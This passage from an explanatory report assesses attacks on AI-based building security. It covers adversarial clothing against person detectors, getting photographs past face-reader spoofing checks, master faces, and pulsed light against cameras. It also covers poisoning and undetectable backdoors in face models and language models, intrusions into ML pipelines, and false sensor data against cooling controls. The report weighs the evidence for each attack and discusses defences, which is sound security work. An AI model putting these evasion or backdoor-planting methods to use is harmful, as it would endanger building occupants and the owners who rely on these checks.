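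The shirt worked against the visible-light detector up to 30 metres from the camera. Farther away, the pattern was too small and blurred, although the shirt still worked in infrared. The shirt also worked only within a viewing angle of 35 degrees. An intruder could stay within these limits for one camera at the end of a corridor, but would find it harder with two cameras covering the loading bay from different sides.

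Other clothing works from more directions. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports that, in physical tests, a camouflage outfit had a success rate above 90 per cent from most angles in a full circle around the wearer. Ordinary camouflage had almost no effect, which is good evidence that the computed pattern was responsible.

Adding a thermal camera does not fully protect a detector either. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026), volunteers wore clothes designed to evade detectors that combine visible and thermal images. The clothes evaded several such detectors in different scenes and at different angles and distances. Other volunteers wore ordinary clothes or clothes with a random pattern for comparison. The test used 5,220 pairs of images from 116 videos, about 45 pairs from each. Images from one video show the same people in the same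 place, so the pairs are not independent trials.

### Single frames and moving people

A success rate for single frames can overstate how well clothing would work against continuous video. Suppose a shirt hides its wearer in 90 per cent of frames, with each frame independent of the others. The chance of staying hidden for 30 frames, about a second of ordinary video, is then 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. In reality, a shirt that works in one frame will probably work in the next, so the chance is higher. But a person crossing a loading bay turns, bends down and passes under different lights, and any of these changes could make the shirt fail.

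*Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025) tracks a detector's confidence over a 327-frame walking sequence. With earlier clothing patterns, the confidence repeatedly jumped back up, but with a pattern optimised for whole sequences, it stayed near zero throughout. Video therefore helps defend against patterns designed for single images, but attackers can design patterns for video too.

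Whether the attack succeeds also depends on the alarm rule. If the loading-bay camera raises an alarm after a single detection, the shirt has to hide the intruder in every frame. If the installer requires five detections in a row to reduce false alarms, the shirt can fail occasionally without setting off the alarm.

Many surveillance systems also have a tracker, software that links detections in successive frames into one person's path. In their review *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) point out that hiding someone in one frame may have little practical effect if the system recovers their identity later. They recommend that researchers test attacks over time, with different cameras and distances, and with visible and thermal sensors together.

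Attackers can also target the tracker. *PapMOT* (2025) describes patches that disrupt the tracking of several people at once, including people who are not wearing a patch. Its physical demonstrations show that a tracker can fail in this way, but without a success rate they do not show how often it would. The effect varied with conditions such as distance, lighting and patch size.

### Why hiding does not open a door

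An intruder at the loading bay succeeds if the model fails to detect them. A stranger at the staff door needs impersonation, which means getting the model to accept them as somebody on the staff list, because the door stays closed to anyone the face reader does not recognise.

*From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya et al., 2026) shows how misleading a success rate can be without this distinction. Five volunteers each held a smartphone showing an adversarial pattern near their mouth, in front of a commercial face recognition camera. The researchers could not inspect the camera's model, so they computed the patterns on three other face recognition models. For each method, they made five patterns per volunteer and tried each pattern five times, for a total of 125 trials.

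The two new methods succeeded in 48 and 56 per cent of trials, compared with 24 to 28 per cent for three earlier methods. A black screen, a white screen or a random pattern did not prevent recognition. This is good evidence that the attacks transfer to a commercial product, although five people are a small sample. But success meant that the camera failed to identify an authorised user correctly. Such an attack could help a banned visitor get past a camera that compares faces with a watchlist, but at the staff door it would mostly keep Anna out.

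### Getting a photograph past a face reader

A simple way to impersonate someone to a face reader is to hold up their photograph. Many face readers therefore include a spoofing check, a model meant to distinguish a live face from a picture or mask. In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) attacked complete systems that run a spoofing check, a picture-quality check and a face matcher in sequence. In their method, AdvColor, the attacker shines coloured light on a printed photograph. The light makes the spoofing check accept the photograph as a live face, and the matcher then correctly recognises the person in it.

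The coloured light raised the share of prints that passed the spoofing check from 7 per cent to 96 per cent under the best conditions. Cao and colleagues also report an "overall" success rate of 88 per cent, but this is a share of only the pictures that had already passed the spoofing and quality checks. At most 84 per cent of all the pictures (0.96 × 0.88) therefore got through the whole sequence.

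In digital tests, AdvColor needed an average of 76 queries to find a colour for an unchanging picture, and 24,315 to find one that also worked at different angles and in different lighting. An attacker would therefore have to practise beforehand on a copy of the spoofing check. Some colours worked for many photographs, however, so an attacker who had found one could reuse it against the same model.

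The researchers did these tests without a working door reader. They photographed the prints with a phone on a tripod and gave the pictures to the models on a computer. They also tried 500 photographs taken under randomly chosen colours of light on the spoofing checks of two commercial products, and only 10.6 and 3.2 per cent passed. One obstacle was that the picture had to include the area around the face, which exposed the edges of the paper. Another was that one product often rejected pictures taken in coloured light before the spoofing check began.

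The commercial results leave it unclear how secure the products are. The researchers had not optimised the colours for these products, so a better-prepared attacker might do better. But they gave no pass rate for the same prints in white light, so it is also unclear how much the colour helped. Even a 3.2 per cent pass rate could matter at a door that allows unlimited attempts. If the attempts were independent, 20 would give a 48 per cent chance of passing the check at least once.

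### Blending two faces

In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) used a reflection instead of coloured light. A sheet of glass in front of the attacker reflects the target's face from a screen, so the camera records a mixture of the two faces. They made videos with 100 identities and tested five face matchers, three spoofing checks and four detectors of digitally blended faces.

Evading the matchers was much easier than impersonating a chosen person. The reported evasion rate was 35 to 45 per cent, depending on the matcher, but at the stricter of two thresholds the matchers accepted the mixture as the chosen target in no more than 7.3 per cent of frames. One matcher, ArcFace, never accepted the mixture as the target at this threshold but matched 13.5 per cent of frames to a third person who was in neither picture. Such a match would still open the staff door if the third person worked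 there.

Even the stricter threshold, with a false match rate of 1 per cent, was far too loose for controlling a door. At that rate, one stranger in a hundred matches any given person by chance. With 200 people on the staff list, about 87 per cent of strangers would match at least one of them without any attack.

The results for the spoofing checks are also hard to interpret. In place of live attackers, the researchers used pictures on a laptop screen, which a spoofing check should reject. The three checks accepted 90 to 95 per cent of these pictures as live faces without a reflection, and 80 to 96 per cent with a strong one. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that a reflection can defeat a working spoofing check.

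### Matching anybody on the list

A stranger who only wants to get in can use a master face, a synthetic face that matches unusually many people, instead of impersonating Anna in particular. Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* that earlier master faces did no better than chance against modern systems. They improved the attack by buying access to the commercial recognition service that the target system uses. The service compares any two pictures and returns a similarity score. An attacker can use many such scores to work out how the service arranges faces by similarity, then choose a small set of faces that together match as many people as possible.

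Within 30 attempts, this attack raised the chance of impersonation to as much as 9.5 times the chance from ordinary false matches. The absolute chance can still be small. If one stranger in 10,000 matches a given user by chance, 30 attempts with different faces succeed about 0.3 per cent of the time. The largest increase at that false-match rate, 8.17 times, would raise this to about 2.4 per cent. The chance is higher at a reader that compares each face with all 200 people on file, but the attacker would also have to get a synthetic face past the spoofing check.

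Attackers can do much more if they receive the confidence score after each attempt, because they can see whether each change to the picture has helped. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, achieved a success rate above 92 per cent against Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face recognition service, with only 100 queries for each identity. They used a confidence threshold of 99, the recommended setting for law enforcement. An attacker learns much less from a staff door that simply opens or stays shut, so vendors have a good reason not to display the score.

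### Pulsed light against the camera itself

An attacker can also spoil the picture before a model receives it. Many cameras take several exposures in quick succession and combine them, using short exposures to preserve detail in bright areas and long ones for dark areas. This works only if the lighting stays roughly the same. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) pointed a flashing light at cameras so that some exposures received much more light than others. The combined picture could then come out too dark, too bright or with little contrast. The attack doesn't exploit anything a model has learned, and would also spoil the picture for a guard watching the screen.

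The researchers tested eight cameras, including home security cameras, a smartphone and a driver-assistance camera. Because any bright light can disturb a camera, they compared the attack on seven of them with a steady light of matched brightness and a light that flashed at random frequencies. The timing of the flashes mattered on a Wyze Battery Cam Pro, a home security camera. The attack triggered its automatic response to poor visibility in all 10 trials, while neither of the other lights triggered it in any of 10 trials.

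Domeke and colleagues report extreme darkening in 33.7 per cent of the Wyze camera's frames, but this is relative to the picture under steady light. The median brightness was 11.2 with no added light, 68.2 under the steady light and 9.0 under attack. The attack therefore made a dark scene only slightly darker, and mostly prevented the picture from brightening as it did under the other lights.

Results also varied between cameras. Another indoor security camera lost contrast in parts of the picture but did not go dark, and some cameras produced brighter pictures. A camera that was not combining exposures also darkened in some frames, so combining exposures does not explain every effect. In simulations, the attack became much weaker beyond about 10 metres and had little effect in daylight.

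The researchers found that a driver-assistance system stopped displaying its planned path while the light was flashing, but they could not tell which part of the system was responsible. They did not test whether a person detector failed. At the loading bay, the attack would be most plausible at night and at close range. An intruder would have to point a flashing light at the camera, and a Wyze camera might respond by switching on its own spotlight. Covering the lens would be simpler but easier to recognise as tampering.

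### From the laboratory to the building

How well these results carry over to a building depends heavily on the attacker's knowledge of the model. The patch of Thys and colleagues worked poorly on an unfamiliar model design, and the coloured light of Cao and colleagues got far fewer prints past the commercial spoofing checks. The smartphone patterns of Leonenkova and colleagues transferred better, but they only had to prevent a correct match. An intruder without access to the model is therefore likely to succeed less often than in the best laboratory results, especially at impersonation. Buying the same camera and practising on it could make up some of the difference.

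The age of the detectors is another reason for caution, since the four that Long and colleagues attacked date from 2015 to 2020. In visible light, the shirt worked least well on DETR, one of the newer ones, but four detectors are too few to show a trend. Results on old detectors can still be relevant because a building may keep a camera for many years without replacing its detector, but they are weaker evidence about new cameras.

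Finally, a person may notice what the model misses. A guard watching the loading bay would still see an intruder whose clothing hides them from the detector, and might notice that the clothing is unusual. The heated T-shirt makes the wearer less conspicuous on the way to the building, but its pattern is visible while it works. But a guard with 40 cameras to watch may look at a picture only after the model has raised an alarm. At an unattended door, there may be nobody to notice coloured light or a photograph.

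People who work in the industry seem to worry less than many researchers about whether an attack is visible. Cao and colleagues asked 40 of them to compare almost invisible digital changes with more obvious methods such as patches and coloured light. Seventy-eight per cent thought the obvious methods were more harmful, and 98 per cent thought they were easier to carry out. This was a small online survey of opinions and doesn't show how often such attacks happen. An intruder probably cares more about cheap equipment and an unattended door than about a pattern nobody can see. The intruder would still appear in the recording, which could help an investigator who had another reason to look at it.

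## Experiments on poisoned training and the machine learning pipeline

Unlike an intruder in an adversarial shirt, who has to work with the camera's model as it is, an attacker who can influence training can prepare the model in advance and later trigger an error with something as ordinary as a pair of sunglasses. This method works very well in laboratory face recognition. The attacker's main difficulty is gaining influence over the training of a model that somebody will later install at a door.

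### The stages of the pipeline

Suppose the vendor of the reader at the staff door collects photographs of faces and pays contractors to label each with an identity. To save time, the vendor starts from pretrained weights, the internal numbers of a model that someone else has trained on a large collection. Training code adjusts these weights, a model store keeps the finished versions, and an update server delivers one of them to the readers. Some readers keep learning from the people who use them.

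| Stage | What the attacker needs | What the result looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Collected data | A way to add pictures, such as posting them where the vendor collects | Genuine-looking pictures, some of which show the trigger |
| Labels | A job with the labelling contractor, or access to its software | Ordinary pictures under the wrong names |
| Pretrained weights | A published model that the vendor chooses to download | An accurate model that already contains a backdoor |
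| Training code | The ability to change the code or its source of random numbers | Clean data, but a model with hidden behaviour |
| Model store | Permission to write to the store | A file that has changed since training |
| Delivery to devices | Control of the update server | Readers that run a model the vendor never approved |
| Updates from live data | Repeated access to the sensor | A stored face that drifts towards the attacker's |

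An attacker can post pictures, publish a pretrained model or stand in front of a reader every morning without breaking into anything. Attacks on the other stages generally require a dishonest insider or a conventional intrusion. Corrupting the vendor's model may affect every building that installs it, while corrupting a reader's live updates affects only that reader.

### Poisoning as a problem with two levels

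At the lower level of the problem, the developer trains the model. Let D be the honest training data, P the attacker's additions and θ the model's weights. Training looks for the weights that make the total error on all the data as small as possible:

θ*(P) = the θ that minimises error(θ, D) + error(θ, P)

At the upper level, the attacker chooses P, knowing that the developer will train on it:

choose P to minimise error(θ*(P), T) + error(θ*(P), V)

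Here T contains pictures with the trigger, labelled with the wrong answer the attacker wants, and V contains ordinary pictures with correct labels. The V term keeps the model accurate on ordinary pictures so that the developer doesn't notice the attack.

A simple spoofing check shows how the levels interact. It gives each picture a sharpness score from 0 to 1 and sets its threshold halfway between the average scores of live faces and printed photographs. The developer trains it on 100 live faces that average 0.8 and 100 prints that average 0.2, so the threshold is 0.5. The check rejects an attacker's print that scores 0.45. The attacker then slips 15 pictures that score 0 into the training data, labelled as live faces. The average for live faces falls to 80/115, or about 0.70, the threshold falls to 0.448, and the print passes. With 14 such pictures, the threshold would be 0.451 and the print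 would still fail. If ordinary prints score below 0.4 and live faces above 0.5, the poisoned check still classifies them all correctly.

The upper level is easy to solve here because training only involves calculating two averages. For a deep network, finding the best P could require retraining the model for every candidate. Many experimenters avoid this search by adding pictures that show the trigger and labeling them all as the target person, so that the model learns to associate the trigger with that person.

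### Why a backdoor passes an accuracy test

Developers usually measure a model's accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled pictures that they did not use in training. If 3 of 10,000 test pictures show somebody in the trigger sunglasses, and the backdoor makes the model misidentify all three, the measured accuracy falls by 0.03 percentage points. If nobody in the test set wears the sunglasses, the backdoor does not change the measured accuracy.

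Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that buys a model for approving loans. Random spot checks will not reveal wrong behaviour on inputs that are rare in ordinary data. A larger test set of the same kind measures ordinary accuracy more precisely, but the backdoor does not affect that accuracy.

### Sunglasses, tape and earrings

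*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) reports an early test with real glasses as the trigger. For two of the people who wore the sunglasses, 40 poisoned training examples were enough for the attack to succeed 100 per cent of the time. Reading glasses worked less well.

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) tested seven everyday objects as backdoor triggers, including sunglasses, a bandana, white tape and clip-on earrings. They took 3,205 pictures of ten volunteers with and without the objects and trained three networks to tell them apart. In the poisoned training pictures, people wore one of the objects and were all labeled as the same target person.

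When a quarter of the training pictures were poisoned, the networks labelled people wearing sunglasses as the target in 94 to 100 per cent of tests. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at 99 or 100 per cent. Networks without a backdoor labelled pictures as the target about 10 per cent of the time, the rate expected by chance with ten people.

Attacks that used other objects were easier to notice. Earrings succeeded only 58 to 85 per cent of the time, and they reduced one network's ordinary accuracy to 63 per cent, which any test would reveal. The researchers traced this to the earrings' position, since face models rely mostly on the middle of the face. When the earrings were placed on the face, success rose from 69 to 99 per cent.

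Wenger and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to poison 15 to 25 per cent of the training data. Their training set was small, with about 428 clean pictures, so these percentages correspond to only about 75 to 145 poisoned ones. In a further test they added pictures of 65 public figures, which the attacker could not alter. Sunglasses still triggered the backdoor every time, although success with white tape fell to 68 per cent. Digitally pasting sunglasses into the training pictures also produced a backdoor that real sunglasses set off, so an attacker does not need to photograph people wearing them.

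Four existing methods for finding backdoors did poorly. One, Neural Cleanse, searches for a small change that makes a model give the same answer for any picture. It flagged only 10 per cent of the models with a sunglasses backdoor. Another method found about 40 per cent of the poisoned pictures, but removing them and retraining reduced the attack's success by less than 2 per cent. The methods assume that poisoned pictures cause unusual activity inside the model, but a real object on a real face causes fairly normal activity.

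A physical trigger never looks exactly the same twice. *Trembling triggers* (2020) points out that earlier tests of face backdoors used identical triggers in training and in the attack, but that an attack's success in practice depends on how much the trigger can change. Sunglasses and bandanas still work as triggers after a good deal of change, since Wenger and colleagues' attack survived blurring, compression and noise.

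More recent work uses triggers that look like part of the face. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) describes a backdoored model that recognises the attacker correctly until he puts on a certain style of makeup, and then accepts him as somebody else. *FIDA* (2026) uses makeup or the shape of the eyebrows as the trigger. A guard would be unlikely to suspect either. But *FIDA* notes that such triggers may not be robust in uncontrolled physical conditions, so sunglasses remain the better-tested trigger.

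### From ten volunteers to a staff door

The networks in these early experiments could only choose among people whose pictures were in the training data. The reader at the staff door, which its vendor trained before Anna joined the company, instead compares her face with the list of numbers it stored when she enrolled. Researchers call this open-set recognition. A vendor's training data contains no label for the building manager, so an attacker cannot simply attach that label to pictures of sunglasses.

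Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) found in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* that the older attacks performed poorly on open-set systems, but made backdoors work on these systems by changing the loss function, the formula that training is designed to minimise. To do this, an attacker needs to control the training code as well as the data.

Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, planted an open-set backdoor by poisoning the data alone. The backdoor makes the model produce similar lists of numbers for all faces with the trigger. The attack requires an accomplice on the staff, who wears the trigger when enrolling. From then on, a stranger who wears it matches the accomplice's entry.

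Le Roux and colleagues also attacked the other models in a face reader. They tested 20 combinations of models and 15 attack scenarios, and found that a backdoor in one model can be enough to compromise the whole system. In one scenario, the backdoor is in the model that locates the eyes, nose and mouth. When the trigger is present, the model outputs positions rotated by 30 degrees, so the system crops and straightens the face wrongly. Two badly straightened faces may then match each other. In another scenario, the spoofing check accepts a photograph as a live face if the photograph contains the trigger. So a vendor who trains the face matcher carefully is still exposed if they download the spoofing check from a stranger. The researchers pasted the triggers into digital pictures, so these results are weaker evidence about a person wearing a trigger in front of a camera.

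An attacker with an accomplice may not need to poison the training data. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes an attack on an unaltered model in which the accomplice enrols while wearing a computed pattern, and other people who wear the same pattern then match the accomplice. The paper describes poisoning as far from feasible for most attackers, because they don't know which system they face and cannot change its training data. Either attack would be harder if a receptionist supervised enrolment and asked people to take off masks and glasses.

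### Readers that go on learning

Faces change with age, beards and glasses, so some face readers update a person's stored template (the list of numbers that represents the face) each time they accept the person. Giulio Lovisotto, Simon Eberz and Ivan Martinovic showed in *Biometric Backdoors* (2019) how an attacker can exploit these updates.

In a simplified example, faces lie along a line, with Anna's template at 0 and a stranger at 10. A face reader accepts any face within 4 of the template, then moves the template a quarter of the way towards the new picture. The stranger cannot get in with his own face. But if he changes his appearance enough to register at 4, perhaps with patterned glasses, the reader lets him in and moves the template to 1. Next time he can register at 5. After six visits the template is at 6, and the reader accepts his undisguised face. Anna can no longer get in, which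 would expose the attack. If her own visits pull the template back, or the reader keeps several templates for her, both of them may get in.

Attackers who knew the face recognition network succeeded in over 70 per cent of cases with fewer than ten attempts to insert a picture. Those who had to work from a substitute network succeeded in about 15 per cent. The researchers also proposed a defence that checks whether updates keep moving the template in the same direction, as poisoned updates do. It detected over 99 per cent of attacks after two insertions, but it also produces false alarms, because a growing beard moves the template steadily too.

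More recent research has looked at models that update all their weights as new data arrives. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2025) introduces two attacks designed to survive these updates, which might otherwise remove a backdoor. An attacker could also gradually shift the readings of the cooling plant's anomaly detector.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of a language model's training text, so large models would take a lot of work to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned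 documents through the training text.

Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in gibberish. A model with a working backdoor writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The backdoor worked in models of every size tested when the training text included 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. In smaller experiments on fine-tuning, a later stage of training on selected examples, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data.

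Harmful behaviour in a building would be more complicated than writing gibberish. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the further training that turns a language model into a safe assistant. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

The result matters directly for the assistant that reads tenants' emails, but it may not carry over to the face reader or the loading-bay camera. A language model learns by predicting each token (a fragment of text) from those before it. Each poisoned document contained 400 to 900 tokens of gibberish, so it gave the model hundreds of predictions to learn from, while a labelled face provides only one label. A trigger phrase is also identical every time, while sunglasses look different from one image to the next. Developers of language models collect text from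 the open web, where anyone can write, whereas a vendor of face readers may buy its photographs or take its own.

Some evidence points the other way. The 75 to 145 pictures in Wenger and colleagues' experiment are fewer than 250, and sunglasses still worked as a trigger when the training data included many more people. But these researchers adjusted only the last layers of pretrained networks, using a small dataset. Settling the question would require an experiment that keeps the number of poisoned pictures fixed while enlarging the training set of an open-set face reader from thousands of pictures to millions.

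### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable. In their attack, whoever trains the model, such as a company the vendor has hired, delivers it and keeps a secret key. The attacker can use the key to change any input slightly so that the model gets it wrong. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

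One backdoor described in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" uses digital signatures. A signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature check to an honest model. The check treats part of every input, such as the last digits of the pixel values, as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise it behaves as before. An inspector who can only send inputs to the model would have to forge a signature to see any difference. The construction works for any model, and the proof assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. However, an inspector who can open the model may find the check.

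Another construction withstands even an inspector who has all the weights and training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that produces a network with one hidden layer:

output = the sign of the sum of wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Here x is the input. The method draws the numbers in each gᵢ at random and keeps them fixed, while training sets the weights wᵢ. The attacker instead draws each gᵢ so that its product with a secret key k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input then shifts every cosine by half a turn. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), this flips the sign of every term in the sum, and so of the output. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Some modern cryptography depends on the same kind of assumption.

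The attacker only has to tamper with the random numbers, so a vendor could check that the hired company used the right data and code and still receive a model with a backdoor.

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) describes building this backdoor with two ordinary numerical computing libraries. Statistical tests found no difference between the backdoored models and clean ones. Such tests cannot prove that a backdoor is undetectable, but the work suggests that planting one doesn't take special cryptographic software.

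The practical danger is less clear. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that someone without the backdoor key can efficiently find inputs that fool the random Fourier features model at least as well, so the key gives its holder no real advantage over an attacker who uses ordinary evasion. Their own backdoor lets the key-holder find two very different inputs to which a deep network gives almost the same output, which nobody else can do efficiently under standard cryptographic assumptions. In a face reader, this could cause a false match. But the proof covers only networks whose first layer consists of fixed random numbers and whose other layers meet a smoothness condition.

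Two papers from May 2026, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, extend the approach to pretrained image classifiers, which are closer to what a vendor would use. In all these constructions, the attacker makes exact numerical changes to the input. At the staff door, those changes would have to pass through a lens and survive noise and compression. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes could help the signature backdoor tolerate some noise, but that falls well short of a demonstration with a camera.

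The proofs also do not cover every way of planting a backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that a backdoor cannot have this kind of protection if it enters the model only through the labels of poisoned data. If training can teach the model to recognise the trigger from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. In experiments with four language models, defenders reconstructed a learnable trigger rule with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy, close to the attackers' 86 to 94 per cent. When the rule was too hard to learn, both sides did no better than chance. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, which the owner of a building would probably not have until after a break-in, if at all.

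Defenders may be able to counter a backdoor they cannot detect. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input several times and averaging the answers, which cancels the effect of any change much smaller than the noise. The owner has to guess how large the attacker's changes are, and too much noise makes the model useless for honest inputs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it, provided that the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern. It is doubtful that the identities of faces follow such a pattern. Further training is not a reliable way to remove a backdoor, since the 2022 paper shows how to rewrite any network so that ordinary training steps leave it unchanged.

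### Ordinary break-ins to the pipeline

An attacker with access to the vendor's computers can skip poisoning and edit the finished model. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023) shows that simple changes to the weights can make a face recognition model make errors only on chosen people.

A model file can also contain code that attacks the computer that opens it. Many developers have saved models in pickle, a Python format that can hold instructions as well as numbers. The computer carries out these instructions while loading the file. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. This kind of attack happens before the model processes any pictures and does not depend on what the model has learned. Newer formats such as safetensors prevent it by holding only numbers and descriptions of them, but the numbers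 can still contain a backdoor.

In August 2026, attackers exploited a flaw (CVE-2026-64849) in MLflow, a program developers use to record training runs and store finished models. Ahmed's *Attackers Exploit Critical Flaw in MLflow* (2026) puts the program's downloads at 30 million a month. The flaw affects versions before 3.15.0. CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 19 August, according to the Canadian Cyber Centre's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026).

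*U.S. CISA adds an MLflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* (Paganini, 2026) identifies the flaw as a server-side request forgery. It lets someone who has not logged in make the MLflow server send requests for them. The server can often reach internal systems that an outsider cannot, including the cloud service that issues its credentials. *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers used the flaw to steal credentials and other secrets.

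Attackers have exploited software at other stages too. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) describes a flaw in Ray, which developers use to spread training over many computers. If a developer visited a malicious website, an attacker could run programs on the developer's machine. CISA gave US federal agencies three days to fix the flaw. In September CISA listed seven more exploited flaws, and eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) names LiteLLM, a gateway to language models, among the affected products. By late November CISA had also listed a flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images. Suriq's *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026) explains that anyone could write files on its server without logging in.

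The MLflow thefts were conventional intrusions with a new target. The attackers exploited a software flaw to obtain credentials, and would have gained the same from a server unrelated to machine learning. If a thief used the credentials to relabel faces in a vendor's training data, the attack would be a mixed case, as would breaking into the vendor's update server to install a model with a backdoor.

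Besides installing the update and replacing every password and key, the vendor would then have to find out which data the intruder changed and retrain every model that used it. Anyone investigating an intrusion into a training server should therefore check what the intruder could write as well as what they could read.

### Records, signatures and clean tests

The usual defense against tampering with a finished model is to sign it. The vendor calculates a short digital fingerprint of the model file and signs it with a secret key. A reader that checks the signature rejects a file that someone altered in the store or on the way to the building. In April 2025, Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released the first stable version of a free tool for signing models.

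A signature shows that the file has not changed since the key-holder signed it, but not how the model behaves. If the training data was poisoned, the vendor will unknowingly sign a backdoored model, and every reader will accept it. Signing also fails if the intruder steals the key, which is one reason the theft of credentials from training servers matters.

Provenance records list where each picture came from, who labelled it, which pretrained weights the developer used and which version of the code ran. After an intrusion, the vendor can use them to find every model that depends on the affected data. They are less useful for spotting poison in advance, because a record can correctly list a public website as a picture's source even if an attacker posted the picture there.

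For training by an outside company, Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a stronger form of record, a mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed training procedure correctly. To rule out the backdoor they designed, the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training. The customer could supply these, or several parties could generate them together so that only one needs to be honest. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. The customer must also know which procedure to ask for, and a customer who hires a company for its expertise usually does not.

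A clean test set, which the vendor collects independently and keeps away from the training team, can reveal general damage such as the drop in accuracy that earrings caused, but it can reveal a backdoor only if it contains the trigger. A vendor could photograph volunteers in sunglasses, hats, scarves and tape and check whether any object makes different people match each other. This would be cheap and would catch the simplest physical backdoors.

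Finding a backdoor's trigger is difficult because so many objects could be the trigger. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) presents a method that narrows the search. Given a face recognition network with a backdoor, the method included the right trigger, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, among its five best guesses 74 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for simply trying out the candidates. A tester could then check five objects by hand, but would miss the trigger in about a quarter of cases. Some triggers, such as a certain style of eyebrow, may not be among the candidates.

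A building owner can do little of this alone. The owner can insist on signed updates, supervise enrolment and test the reader with a few pairs of sunglasses, but has to rely on the vendor for everything that happened before the reader arrived.

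## Simulated buildings with false sensor data and learned alarms

To attack an office's cooling plant, an attacker usually has to combine the two kinds of attack, first breaking into the building network and then finding false sensor readings that the anomaly detector won't flag. Researchers have studied this mostly in simulations and small testbeds, because few owners would allow an experiment that could overheat an occupied building.

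### False temperatures on a KNX network

Cash, Morales-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *On False Data Injection Attack against Building Automation Systems*, attacked a climate controller with no learned component. They put two small computers between a Siemens temperature sensor and its Siemens controller. One computer received and altered the readings, and the other passed them on. With only one computer on the shared cable, the controller would have received both the true and the false readings, and anyone monitoring the network could easily have noticed.

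The researchers then simulated the effect on a large building in Florida on a July day. The set point was 22 °C, and the attack ran from 7 am to 7 pm. Without an attack, cooling used 1,303.70 kWh over those twelve hours. They tried two strategies:

- adding a fixed bias, such as 1 °C, to every reading;
- replacing every reading with a fixed value slightly above the set point, such as 22.005 °C.

Both strategies raised energy use considerably, according to Cash and colleagues, who show the increases in charts but give no totals in the text.

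A fixed reading with an error of only 0.005 °C can make many controllers keep increasing the cooling, because they add up the remaining error over time and respond to the total. The reading never falls, however cold the room gets. With a bias of 1 °C, the reading still falls as the room cools, and the controller reduces the cooling when the room is really at 21 °C. The researchers describe the effect on comfort as minimal, which is easier to believe for a small bias than for a reading that stays fixed for twelve hours.

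The false temperatures were too plausible to reveal the attack, so Cash and colleagues looked for it in the timing of the messages. Li and colleagues divide the effects of attacks on building controls into corrupting, delaying and blocking signals. This attack deliberately corrupted the readings but also accidentally disturbed the timing of messages. Cash and colleagues trained a model on the gaps between successive messages. It compares the distribution of gaps in a stretch of traffic with the distributions in normal traffic, using a measure that ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1.

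The better of two models classified all the test traffic correctly, in both five-minute and one-hour stretches. However, the researchers recorded only one day of traffic with the attack and one day without it, and kept 30 per cent for testing. That leaves about 14 one-hour test cases or about 170 five-minute ones, but all involve only one attack on one controller. The model also does not use the temperatures themselves, so it would not detect somebody warming the sensor with a lamp.

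### False readings that satisfy the rules

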